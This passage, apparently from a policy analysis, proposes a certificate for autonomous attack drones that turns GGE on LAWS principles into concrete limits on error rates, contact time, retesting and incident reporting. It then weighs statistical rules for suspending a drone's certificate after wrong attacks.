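| Tested error rates | Adequate predictability and reliability, from the July 2026 draft | Separate limits for civilian vehicles and decoys, each with its statistical confidence |
| Maximum time out of contact | A general limit on duration, from GGE on LAWS | One hour of searching, plus a separate limit on the time since the last order |
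| Default to no attack | Timely deactivation or self-neutralisation, from GGE on LAWS | No attack after time expires, after a serious fault or outside the envelope |
| Retesting after changes | Legal review of significant modifications, from GGE on LAWS | New encounter tests after retraining, and new decoy tests when the enemy changes its decoys |
| Incident reports | Internal investigation of possible violations, from GGE on LAWS | Reports of near misses and of the total number of missions, sent to an independent reviewer |

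The certificate as a whole is a synthesis, and the group's drafts contain nothing so specific. The certificate's figures would vary by mission. A drone hunting warships far from shipping lanes could reasonably have a longer time limit than one searching farmland.

The reviewer also needs a rule for suspending the certificate. One option is to wait for statistical evidence that the drone is worse than promised. A drone with exactly a 1 per cent mission error probability would make four or more wrong attacks in 100 missions only about 2 per cent of the time, so four would be strong evidence that the true probability is higher. But by then the drone could have attacked four civilian objects. A stricter rule would suspend the certificate after the first attack on a civilian object, until investigators had found the cause. A drone exactly at its permitted limit has a 63 per cent chance of at least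 one wrong attack in 100 missions, so if all its false targets were civilian, it would have the same chance of being grounded. Armed forces would dislike that, but it would give them a strong reason to buy a recogniser with an error probability well below the limit.
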